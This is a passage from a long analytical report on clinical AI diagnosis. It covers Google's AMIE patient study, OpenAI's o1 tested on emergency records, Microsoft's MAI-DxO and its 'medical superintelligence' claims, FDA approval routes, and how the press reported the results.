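Another doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. This supervisor was instructed to interrupt if the patient or someone else was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

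Of 114 patients who started, 100 completed the conversation and 98 of those also saw a doctor as planned. The supervisors stopped no conversations on safety grounds, but the preprint describes three in which they spoke up. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), citing the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

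By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Gatekeeper's leaks, no stops in 100 conversations means the true rate is probably below 3%. The practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study. At a rate of 3%, a supervisor would have needed to stop the conversation in about 44 of them, so the study doesn't rule out a problem that a busy clinic would notice.

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants had to speak English and use a computer rather than a phone. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants gave their age as 50 or older. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise someone who did. MAI-DxO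 would constantly have to recognise such patients if Microsoft tested it in an emergency department.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues report that other patient-facing chatbots have also needed few interventions. One of them is Alan Health's Mo, whose replies to patients must each be rated by a physician within 15 minutes. Because these systems were closely supervised, their low intervention rates are not evidence that they would be safe without supervision.

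### Was AMIE right?

Three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%).

The last figure is the most comparable to an SDBench score, because the Judge accepts only one answer. It is well below MAI-DxO's 80.3% on the emergency cases, but AMIE's task was harder in that it had to work from the conversation alone, with no examination, tests or medical records.

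The standard may have favoured AMIE slightly. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, often because the illness went away by itself and the record contained only the doctor's best judgement. Many of those doctors had read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced their judgement, AMIE would get credit for agreeing with a diagnosis it had suggested. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, although the difference was not statistically significant.

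Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues also compared AMIE's differential diagnoses and its plans for tests and treatment with those of the patients' own doctors. Evaluators who didn't know which were AMIE's found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective.

The doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient, read the medical record and, in many cases, read AMIE's interview. That may explain the difference in cost, because a doctor who has felt a patient's abdomen can skip tests that a chatbot would reasonably recommend. In simulation, diagnosis cost far less with MAI-DxO's cheaper settings than with doctors, but in a hospital the doctors would have this advantage. However, AMIE had no equivalent of Dr. Stewardship to argue for cheaper tests,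 so its plans may be a poor guide to what MAI-DxO would recommend.

AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on, whether or not it was right. In the conversations that ended with a wrong list, further questions did not improve its accuracy. MAI-DxO stops investigating when the base model rates its own certainty as high enough. If that rating is as uninformative as AMIE's confidence, the panel will sometimes stop early on patients who need more investigation. The planned study could test this by recording the panel's certainty at each step and comparing it with the final diagnoses.

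### What patients and doctors thought of AMIE

Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the conversation with AMIE and remained more positive after the appointment. Most patients rated AMIE well for politeness, listening and explaining. Fewer than half felt confident that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

Doctors completed surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those visits, they had no chance to read the transcript, partly because research staff had to email it to them. For the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing 33 times and somewhat harmful once. In interviews, doctors compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student and said that patients arrived with a clearer story, which left more time to discuss treatment.

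In Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Schaekermann (2026) drew a broader conclusion from this. The interviews do suggest it, but they covered 20 patients and the ten doctors who saw the most participants, and there was no comparison group of patients who prepared in some other way. Spending half an hour writing down their symptoms might have helped the patients just as much. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and one of its senior authors, Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess, was a visiting researcher at Google during part of it.

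### An OpenAI model and 76 emergency patients

Peter Brodeur and Rodman also worked on the April 2026 *Science* study that compared an OpenAI model with physicians, as did Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. That paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), reports six experiments. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

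OpenAI's o1 and two experienced hospital doctors each read what the record contained at three moments and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The graders usually said that they could not tell whether a list came from a person or a model. A list passed if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close:

| Information available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
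|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

News reports usually gave the figures for triage, where the model's lead over the better doctor was 9 patients out of 76. By admission, the lead was 2 patients. It was largest when there was least to read, which suggests that AI advice might help most early in a visit. However, the experiment did not grade decisions about who needs treatment at once and who needs a bed, which are usually the urgent ones at that stage.

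These were real patients, but the model only read their notes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the task a blinded second opinion rather than real-time decision-making. MAI-DxO's planned study will go further by requiring the system to get the history from the patient.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the researchers had not analysed where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. Such an analysis would have had little data. The model got 25 of the 76 patients wrong at triage, and splitting those errors by age and language would leave only a handful in each group.

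One of the experiments on written cases looked at diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which the Judge on SDBench does not grade. From the opening description of a case, o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, typically listed 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. A model that scores higher on finding the right diagnosis therefore won't necessarily be better at avoiding the most dangerous mistakes.

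An earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, drew a stronger conclusion from much the same results. The word "superhuman" does not appear in the *Science* version. Rodman was more modest in an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*. He said the study shows that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, which "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

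### What happens when doctors can see the advice

Two earlier experiments give some idea of how doctors use a model's answers. In a randomised trial on diagnosis, 50 generalists worked through written cases either with GPT-4 or with their usual reference materials only. The other experiment asked what to do next for a patient, and had 46 doctors in each group. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues give the median scores:

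| Task | GPT-4 alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors with usual resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Next steps in care, five cases | 42% | 41% | 34% |

Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' diagnoses. It narrowed the 18-point gap between the doctors and the model by 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. In the terms used above, *a* was low. The doctors may have asked the model the wrong questions, or they may have seen its answer and preferred their own.

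On the next steps in care, the doctors with GPT-4 closed 7 points of the 8-point gap. Xing suggested that they may have been deferring to the model without thinking independently, which is possible, but average scores cannot show it. Doctors who copied every answer would score about 42%, and so might doctors who accepted some good suggestions and made different mistakes. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to count how often doctors with access to the model made the same error when it was wrong.

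A trial could do this simply by planting errors. Some doctors would receive correct advice and others plausible but wrong advice, all on written cases so that no patient is at risk. The first group would give an estimate of *a* and the second an estimate of *b*. Microsoft could run this experiment with MAI-DxO's transcripts before any doctor used the system in practice. It would be worth testing the advice with and without the panel's written debate, since a fluent objection from Dr. Challenger might help doctors notice an error or might make a wrong diagnosis look well tested.

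Doctors in the AMIE study read the transcript for 44 visits and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25 of them. Nobody measured whether those changes were improvements. The supervising doctors warned that clinicians might rely on AMIE too much or fixate on its first suggestion.

Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use for this technology is to spot errors before they happen, by giving an early signal when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction. Such a system would alert the doctor only when the two disagreed. That would save reading time, but in the example above, the doctor would be right in half of the disagreements where one side was right. The value of an alert would then depend on whether it gave a reason the doctor could check, such as a test result that didn't fit.

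### How large would a decisive trial have to be?

A trial that settled the matter would randomly assign some patients to doctors who see the AI's advice and others to doctors who do not. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance, is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the error rate without the AI and p₂ is the rate with it. If the AI reduced diagnostic errors from 20% to 15.2%, the gain of 48 patients per 1,000 in the earlier example, a trial would need about 980 patients in each group to detect the difference. Serious harm is much rarer than diagnostic error, so detecting a reduction from 1% of patients to 0.75% would take nearly 22,000 in each group. Trials are therefore likely to measure errors first, and a fall in errors would still leave some doubt about how much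 patients' health had improved.

Google and Included Health, a US healthcare provider, have started a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The study was still under way when Google Research published *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Its results would bear on MAI-DxO only indirectly, because patients in virtual care cannot be physically examined and are usually less ill than hospital patients.

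### How much has carried over from simulation?

Diagnostic AI's ability has carried over to real patients better than its lead over doctors has. AMIE is the clearest example, because Google tested versions of it in simulated consultations with actors and in a clinic with real patients. In the simulations, it was better than primary care doctors at diagnosis and planning care. In the clinic, AMIE and the doctors were about equal overall, but the doctors were better on cost and practicality.

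Part of the reason is probably that the simulations held the doctors back by making them consult by text chat, which few of them do at work. In the clinic, they saw patients in person or by video. The doctors compared with MAI-DxO also had to type their questions, so some of its 47-point lead on the NEJM cases is likely to disappear in the clinic too. It is hard to say how much, because AMIE's patients mostly had complaints that are common in primary care, and seeing a patient in person will not help a generalist recognise a disease they have never heard of, such as Erdheim-Chester disease.

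Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, most consistently on trust. Patients who doubt that a chatbot will keep their information private may not tell it things that matter for a diagnosis, such as drinking hand sanitizer.

The accuracy of OpenAI's models fell less between published cases and hospital records. On 70 NEJM cases, o1-preview's list included the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time. For the 76 emergency patients, o1's figure was 81.6% by the time of admission. The 7-point drop is only a rough measure because the patients and models differ, but it does not suggest that the ability depends on a journal's tidy presentation of a case.

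Nearly all of this evidence comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, which will also host the MAI-DxO study and whose staff are unusually experienced in testing AI. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that good results on cases from Boston reveal little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Testing MAI-DxO at a second hospital, preferably a small one with fewer specialists, would be more informative than a larger study in Boston.

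## What does Microsoft mean by "medical superintelligence"?

Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform today's strongest human-led health systems, both in medical reasoning and in coordinating care at every stage. Сизов reports this definition from "Medical superintelligence: foundations and aspirations", a kind of manifesto that accompanied the *Science* study and appeared in *BMJ Digital Health and AI* the same week. MAI-DxO has met only a small part of the definition, because Microsoft has tested it only on diagnosis, against generalists working alone.

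### How the meaning changed

King and Nori used the phrase "medical superintelligence" in the title of their June 2025 announcement but did not define it. They came closest to a definition when they wrote that AI can combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, and that its clinical reasoning in many respects exceeds that of any individual physician. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Wired that the result was "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", according to *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

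When King, Nori and three colleagues launched the consumer service Copilot Health in 2026, they used "medical superintelligence" to mean health AI that would ultimately have a general physician's breadth and a specialist's depth. The October definition is much harder to meet. Hospitals already get breadth and depth by employing many kinds of specialist, so an AI could fit the earlier description and still do no better than a good hospital.

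The word "superintelligence" alone usually means something far more ambitious. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry uses it for an AI that could master anything it was set to learn and outperform all of humanity, working together, at every task. Medical superintelligence covers one field, and its standard is today's health systems. That standard will stay the same even if hospitals improve over the next few years by adopting AI themselves.

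### Which parts are untested?

| Part of the definition | What Microsoft has tested | What it has not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the strongest health systems | Comparison with individual generalists | Comparison with specialists, teams or whole hospitals |
| Medical reasoning | Diagnosis, and the choice of questions and tests | Choice of treatment, urgency, likely course of the disease |
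| Coordination | Nothing | Referrals, handovers, follow-up |
| Every stage of care | From the first complaint to the diagnosis | Prevention, treatment, monitoring |

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the post that announced the *Science* results, acknowledges that diagnosis is only one part of care. Once the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease had a diagnosis, for example, someone would still have to choose a drug, monitor her heart and kidneys, treat her hormone problem and make sure each specialist knew what the others had prescribed.

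Even a perfect score on SDBench could not show that MAI-DxO had outperformed a strong health system. The answer key consists of the hospitals' own conclusions, so the Judge marks MAI-DxO wrong whenever it disagrees with them, and the best it can do is match them. To show that an AI had done better, researchers would need evidence beyond the original diagnosis, such as a later correction, a post-mortem or the patient's recovery. They could also compare how quickly and cheaply the AI and the hospital reached the same answer.

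*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reviews comparisons between physicians and AI. It finds that AI's clinical reasoning is advancing rapidly, but that the results "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". It calls for standardised tests built around tasks that reflect the complexity of real care, according to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026). Such tests could cover more of the reasoning in Microsoft's definition. Coordination would be harder to test because it often fails between tasks, as when a hospital gets a worrying result and nobody tells the family doctor.

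### The Mayo Clinic model

Microsoft's largest health project is a model it is developing with Mayo Clinic, a non-profit US hospital group. Сизов reports that the partners announced it in June 2026 and that Microsoft plans to release it in 2027. They say it will support earlier diagnosis and more personalised treatment.

Mayo Clinic is contributing medical expertise and de-identified patient data, including data that follow the same patients over time. Microsoft is contributing engineering, computing and AI. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals, where the partners can test and refine it. Microsoft plans to offer it later to other organisations through Azure Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. The announcement gives no financial terms.

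De-identified data are data without names and other identifying details. US privacy law allows a hospital to share such data without asking patients if it removes 18 listed types of identifier or an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Long medical histories are harder to de-identify than single test results. A record of a woman in her sixties with Erdheim-Chester disease might identify her even without her name. In their announcement, Mayo and Microsoft don't specify the de-identification method or say whether patients can opt out.

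The release date may apply only to a first version. FutureParty's *Microsoft And Mayo Clinic Are Building A Medical AI Model* reports that Suleyman said the programme could take "many years" to train. It also reports plans for a patient assistant on a hospital's online portal.

It is unclear whether medicine needs its own model. Krithik Viswanath and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models beat specialised clinical AI tools in all three evaluations, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). In one, the clinical tools did only about as well as Google Search's AI summaries. But a model trained on Mayo's records would learn from material that public models mostly weren't trained on. The finding is still a reason to compare the Mayo model with the best general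 model, inside and outside MAI-DxO, before a hospital pays extra for it.

### The products that MAI-DxO would join

Suleyman describes MAI-DxO as part of the infrastructure for Microsoft's health work. Since the orchestrator can run on different base models, the Mayo model could in principle replace GPT-5.

Microsoft sells Dragon Copilot, a voice assistant that takes clinicians' dictation, and PowerScribe, which radiologists use to write their reports. In October 2026 the company said it was bringing the teams behind both products into Microsoft AI, along with scientists from Microsoft Research. It sees MAI-DxO as an extension of these tools. For example, software that already transcribes a consultation could pass the text to the panel, which might suggest a question the doctor has not asked.

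Copilot Health is for patients and combines data from more than 50 types of wearable device, records from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers, and laboratory results. Microsoft keeps these data separate from the rest of Copilot, lets users delete them and does not train models on them. King, Nori and their colleagues say new features based on work such as MAI-DxO will reach Copilot Health only after rigorous clinical evaluation.

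### What approval would MAI-DxO need?

King and Nori wrote in 2025 that MAI-DxO was not approved for clinical use and would first need safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. Neither their announcement nor the October 2026 post mentions an application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

In the United States, software intended to diagnose disease generally counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice rather than rely mainly on the software.

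A version of MAI-DxO that gave doctors a second opinion on typed findings might qualify for the exemption. The panel's written list of diseases and objections could help a doctor check the advice, although a doctor in an emergency might not have time to read it. A version that questioned patients and gave them a diagnosis would not qualify, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. A version that could read scans would not qualify either.

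Outside the exemption, the regulatory route depends on risk and precedent. In the 510(k) process, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. A program that can diagnose almost anything has few obvious precedents, so Microsoft would probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

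Being able to replace the base model is useful in research but complicates regulation. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 behaved quite differently on the same NEJM cases, so evidence that MAI-DxO is safe with one model would not show that it is safe with the next. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a company's plan for future changes in advance, but replacing the whole base model may be too large a change for such a plan.

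Microsoft avoids some of these questions by stating that Copilot Health is not intended to deliver clinical diagnoses, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* reports. A product's intended use largely determines whether it is a medical device. It would be hard for Microsoft to maintain that Copilot Health is not intended for diagnosis if MAI-DxO were naming diseases inside the service.

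### Suleyman's forecasts

Suleyman expects that in 2027 medical records will be on the verge of a breakthrough like the one AI has already brought to programming. He thinks models will predict very accurately how a patient's record is likely to develop. He also expects health models to improve by an order of magnitude within 24 to 36 months (late 2028 to late 2029).

Suleyman bases his argument on what he calls a flywheel. A company releases a model, finds out where it fails, fixes the faults and releases a better version, which people use more. He says this drove progress first in chatbots and then in programming, and will start to work for medical records and clinical decisions in 2027.

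Records do suit this approach in one way. A patient's record is a series of dated events, and a model can learn to predict the next event much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Developers can check a long-range prediction without waiting years. They can hide everything after 2020 in an old record, have the model predict what happened next and compare its prediction with the hidden part.

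The comparison with programming is weaker for treatment decisions. A programmer can run two versions of a program and see which works, but a medical record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received. Suppose hospitals send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and 2% of them die, compared with 5% of other pneumonia patients. A model trained on those records would correctly predict a lower risk for the patients with asthma. A doctor who sent them home because of that prediction would be withholding the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

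Microsoft has promised not to train models on Copilot Health users' health data, which also limits how much the models can learn from use. That learning would have to come mainly from Mayo's hospitals and other organisations that agree to it.

In *LLMs Alone Won't Bring Us Medical Superintelligence*, Mullie (2026) argues that today's language models do not reliably learn from experience and can answer a question correctly but later fail on a nearly identical one. The flywheel partly answers the first objection, because developers can retrain a model even if it does not learn by itself. The second objection fits the preprint's finding that running several panels on one case and choosing among their answers improved accuracy. Mullie is the chief AI researcher at Doximity, which makes software for doctors, and so may also have a commercial interest.

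Suleyman's "order of magnitude" claim is hard to test because he doesn't say what he is measuring. Accuracy on the NEJM cases is already above 80% and cannot rise tenfold, so the most natural reading is a tenfold drop in errors. For MAI-DxO, that would mean missing 1.7% of cases instead of 16.8%.

Progress on SDBench has been slower than that. MAI-DxO's error rate was 18.1% with o3 and about 13% with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about a year later. If errors kept falling by the same proportion each year, they would fall by a factor of 2.7 in three years and take about seven years to fall tenfold. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, and Suleyman claims that the pace will increase, but on this measure it would have to more than double for him to be right.

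### King's argument from scarcity

Dominic King argues that demand for medical expertise is growing faster than supply, and that software can help because one system can advise many patients at once and costs little to run. His argument does not depend on when medical superintelligence arrives.

Microsoft's own usage data offer some support. In *Health Check* (2026), Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah analysed more than half a million health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. Questions about symptoms were more common at night, which the researchers take as a sign that people turn to AI when they cannot easily reach a clinician. In nearly one conversation in five, people described their own symptoms, asked about their test results or sought help with managing a condition.

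But expertise is not the only thing in short supply. A clinic that diagnoses more cancers also needs more surgeons, nurses and operating theatres. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* attributes the main problems of health care to coordination and the flow of information across the system, rather than to individual failures. If good care takes five steps, including diagnosis, and each independently goes right 90% of the time, all five go right for 59% of patients. Perfect diagnosis would raise that only to 66%, because the other four steps would still go wrong as often as before.

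This objection applies more to MAI-DxO as Microsoft has tested it than to the company's wider aim, which includes coordination. That aim would require changing how hospitals work. *Exploring an AI-First Healthcare System* notes that organisations usually add AI to existing routines to solve one problem at a time, and that many of these projects are hard to expand.

### Microsoft's commercial interest

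Both men are forecasting demand for products that their employer sells or plans to sell. According to Сизов, Suleyman told TechCrunch that the focus on health could set Microsoft apart from other leading AI companies. In July 2025 he argued that as models become interchangeable, the value will lie in the final layer of orchestration (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*). Microsoft would benefit from that shift because its best diagnostic results depend on OpenAI's models.

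The *Science* results give this view mixed support. The panel barely changed GPT-5's accuracy on the emergency cases, so a hospital that already had GPT-5 would have little reason to pay for the panel to improve diagnoses of its usual patients. A Microsoft spokesperson responded that orchestration helps with the broader problem of improving accuracy and cost together. The panel's savings on tests in the NEJM cases are better evidence for that claim.

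## How did the press and experts receive the study?

Most news reports on the *Science* study gave its accuracy figures correctly, and most explained that the test was a simulation. But several of the most detailed reports quoted nobody outside Microsoft. The 2025 preprint had drawn sharper criticism, and the *Science* version met only some of the critics' demands.

### What reporters told their readers

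Reuters published a story by Lapid on the day the study came out, and other sites, such as KSL in Utah, carried it. Lapid wrote that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who used textbooks and the internet, which is the fairer of the two comparisons. However, she did not mention that the test was a simulation. The story opens by describing a tool that "diagnoses patients step by step", so a reader could easily assume that MAI-DxO had questioned real patients. Lapid also reported that diagnosis costs less when MAI-DxO plans it than when doctors do, but this is true only of the two cheaper settings. The only people quoted in the story, Dominic King and Harsha Nori, work for Microsoft.

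The table shows whether each of six reports included three facts that readers need in order to judge the result.

| Report | The test was a simulation | Specialists did not take part | Much of the accuracy comes from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapid | No | No | No |
| 박 | No | Yes | No |
| EconoTimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yesil | Yes | No | Yes |
| 字母榜 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Сизов | Yes | Yes | Yes |

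The "partly" is for an article that described the doctors as mostly generalists working alone, without adding that specialists usually handle such cases.

Half of the reports left out the base model. Their readers would probably credit Microsoft's panel with the whole lead over the doctors, although GPT-5 accounts for most of it. This fact is harder to report than the other two because it also requires comparing MAI-DxO with the same model without the panel. 字母榜 handled it well by giving GPT-5's accuracy and test costs with and without the panel and pointing out that the panel changed the costs more than the accuracy.

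The technology site TechCrunch seems to have influenced other outlets. 박 credits it with the point that specialists or teams normally diagnose cases this difficult. Сизов makes the same point and quotes King's interview with TechCrunch, so the two writers may not have reached it independently.

Fox News reported on the study on 1 November, ten days after it was published. Its headline included the word "simulated", and the article warned early on of "an important catch behind those numbers", namely that the research was a simulation and the doctors were not specialists working together. International Business Times UK ran a much bolder headline, calling the system "Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors", and did not mention the simulation until the line below.

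The reports also disagree about whether Microsoft had begun a clinical study in Boston. 박 reported that it had, but a day later EconoTimes described the study as planned and without a start date. 박 also called the test on the NEJM cases a clinical validation, a term that usually suggests patients were involved.

### How many times more accurate?

Reporters used three different ratios, depending on which doctors and which cases they chose. Each ratio is MAI-DxO's accuracy divided by the doctors'.

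| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio | Ratio for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, doctors without references | 83.2% | 22.3% | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| NEJM cases, doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The last column is 100% divided by the doctors' accuracy. It shows that even a system that diagnosed every case correctly would have been less than four times as accurate as the doctors who had references or the doctors in the emergency department test.

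The Indian site ummid.com used the largest figure, in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate*. The headline compares the system with "doctors", while the summary below it specifies generalist doctors in controlled tests. The closest match in the *Science* results is the 3.7 in the first row, or about 3.9 with GPT-5.5 as the base model. "Up to 4 times" is therefore a reasonable rounding, but it relies on the least fair comparison.

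박 gave all three ratios in the article and explained which doctors each one referred to. But the subheading applied the 3.7 ratio to both rare diseases and emergencies, more than doubling the correct figure for emergencies, which is 1.7.

Revell wrote for Fox Business that the tool was "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians on complex cases, which matches the paper. In the page's browser title, which shortens the headline and omits "generalist", the tool diagnoses complex cases "twice as well as doctors". The number is still about right, but the claim now seems to cover specialists too.

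The Polish technology site Spider's Web ran the headline *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026), which translates as "Microsoft's new AI crushed doctors in tests. The results are terrifying". In its summary, the site asks more cautiously whether AI could one day match doctors, and reports that Suleyman thinks it could within a few years. The headline and summary are compatible, since a system can beat doctors at one simulated task without being able to do their job.

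These ratios would change if reporters counted wrong answers instead of right ones. In the emergency department test, MAI-DxO was right 1.7 times as often as the doctors, but the doctors were wrong 2.7 times as often as MAI-DxO (53.2% against 19.7%). On the NEJM cases, the doctors with references were wrong 3.8 times as often as MAI-DxO. Reporting the percentages avoids this problem, and a headline such as "83% against 36%" takes up no more room than "more than twice as accurate".

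### Few independent experts commented

Lapid, 박, EconoTimes and 字母榜 quoted no doctor or researcher from outside Microsoft. In April 2026, by contrast, the Science Media Centre collected comments from several university researchers on the study of OpenAI's o1 model.

One physician with no stated tie to Microsoft, Yusuf Yeşil, published an assessment on the day the study appeared. Yeşil specializes in clinical biochemistry and has a commercial interest in the field as the founder of Yesil Science, a health AI company. Yeşil called the result "a measurable step forward on paper" but attributed most of the gain to the base models. Yeşil also warned that high accuracy on cases like those in the study does not make a system safe, and that a correct diagnosis is not the same as a better outcome for the patient.

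Those points are sound, but some details are wrong. Yesil described the cases as static, like examination questions, although SDBench makes participants ask for each finding. The article also described trials as under way or about to start at both Mayo Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess, but only Beth Israel Deaconess is due to test MAI-DxO. Microsoft is building a separate model with Mayo Clinic. At the end, Yesil called such tools "sophisticated lookup engines", which is hard to reconcile with the preprint, in which MAI-DxO has no search tool.

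The most favourable of the longer reports came from 字母榜, a media outlet, rather than from a medical expert. Its headline was that a top journal had vindicated the "AI doctor", and it judged the panel useful. But it concluded more narrowly that an AI team had beaten human doctors working alone in this test, and added that medical superintelligence was still a long way off. Publication in *Science* means that reviewers accepted the methods and the way Microsoft's researchers presented the results. The researchers did not test the system on patients, so publication doesn't vindicate using it on them.

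Outside these reports, the strongest praise for the study came from Microsoft executives. One physician's short article and a few journalists' judgements are not enough to show what doctors or AI researchers in general think of the study.

### The response to the 2025 preprint

Early reports on the preprint also relied on Microsoft's account, and some said so. Galvin's (2025) Euronews report, *New AI tool is better than doctors at diagnosing complicated medical issues*, attributed this claim to Microsoft in its full headline and called the study small. Galvin's summary said the tool diagnosed "the vast majority of patients", although the test used written cases and no patients took part.

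Fortune (2025) listed several limitations that Microsoft's team had acknowledged. The doctors could not use textbooks, colleagues or generative AI, and the cases were all complex. Fortune reported that the doctors had 5 to 20 years of experience, but according to the preprint, about a quarter of them had at least 24 years. King told the magazine that "doctors aren't going anywhere", and Microsoft described the technology as a "complement to doctors and other health professionals".

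The Stack was more sceptical and asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses". Medical students learn that hoofbeats usually mean horses, so they should think of common diseases before rare ones. A system whose accuracy had been shown only on rare diseases might do badly with patients who have common ones.

The harshest criticism came from Dominic Ng, a doctor who posted it on X. According to Mind Matters (2025), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, Ng thought Microsoft had rigged the test in its system's favour. He objected that doctors had already solved the cases, that there were no real patients, and that the doctors in the study could not consult the internet, books or colleagues. Arvind Narayanan (spelled "Narayan" in Mind Matters), a computer scientist at Princeton University, reposted the criticism, but this doesn't show how much of it he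 agreed with.

Mind Matters considered the use of solved cases the most serious problem, because the model might have repeated solutions from its training data. The suspicion was reasonable, but the preprint's results on the newest cases rule out memorization as the main explanation for o3's accuracy. Using solved cases is not itself a flaw, since a test of diagnosis needs known answers. The word "rigged" also goes too far, because the preprint disclosed the ban on references and gave reasons for it.

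In *AI vs doctors*, an article on the blog site of the medical publisher BMJ, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) noted that the research behind the bold claims had not been peer reviewed. They also argued that the test removed resources central to modern medicine, including textbooks, imaging, colleagues and feedback, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

The objection that the study tested too few doctors is weaker than the others. If the true accuracy of individual generalists varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 21 randomly chosen doctors would have a margin of error of about 4 points (1.96 × 10 / √21). MAI-DxO led by around 60 points, so recruiting more doctors of the same kind would hardly have mattered. Adding other kinds of doctor, such as specialists, would have helped more.

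### Which demands did the *Science* version meet?

| Objection in 2025 | Who reported or raised it | What changed in the *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| No peer review | Carvalho and colleagues | Met |
| No reference materials for doctors | Carvalho and colleagues, Mind Matters, Fortune | Met by the open-book condition |
| Only difficult cases | Fortune, The Stack | Partly met by 325 emergency department cases |
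| No help from colleagues | Carvalho and colleagues, Mind Matters, Fortune | Not met |
| No generative AI for doctors | Fortune | Not tested as a separate condition |
| No real patients | Mind Matters | Not met, but Microsoft plans a study |

Peer review was the simplest demand to meet. Reviewers can question the methods, ask for more analysis and require narrower claims, but they do not normally rerun the experiment. Peer review therefore resolves the complaint that nobody independent had examined the paper, but it does not replace having another research group repeat the test.

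Allowing reference materials had the largest effect on the headline claim, which fell from "four times" to "more than twice" as accurate. Critics were right that the ban on these materials had exaggerated MAI-DxO's advantage, but a lead of 47 percentage points remained without it.

The emergency department cases are partly reassuring on The Stack's question about "horses", or common diseases. MAI-DxO recognised common diseases about as well as rare ones, but the test did not include people with the minor complaints that family doctors commonly see.

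Commentators objected to the doctors' lack of colleagues as often as to their lack of reference materials, but Microsoft did not test doctors who could consult each other. Such a test would have been easier to run than the one commentators wanted with real patients. Microsoft could have let two or three doctors discuss each case over a video call, using the same Gatekeeper and Judge.

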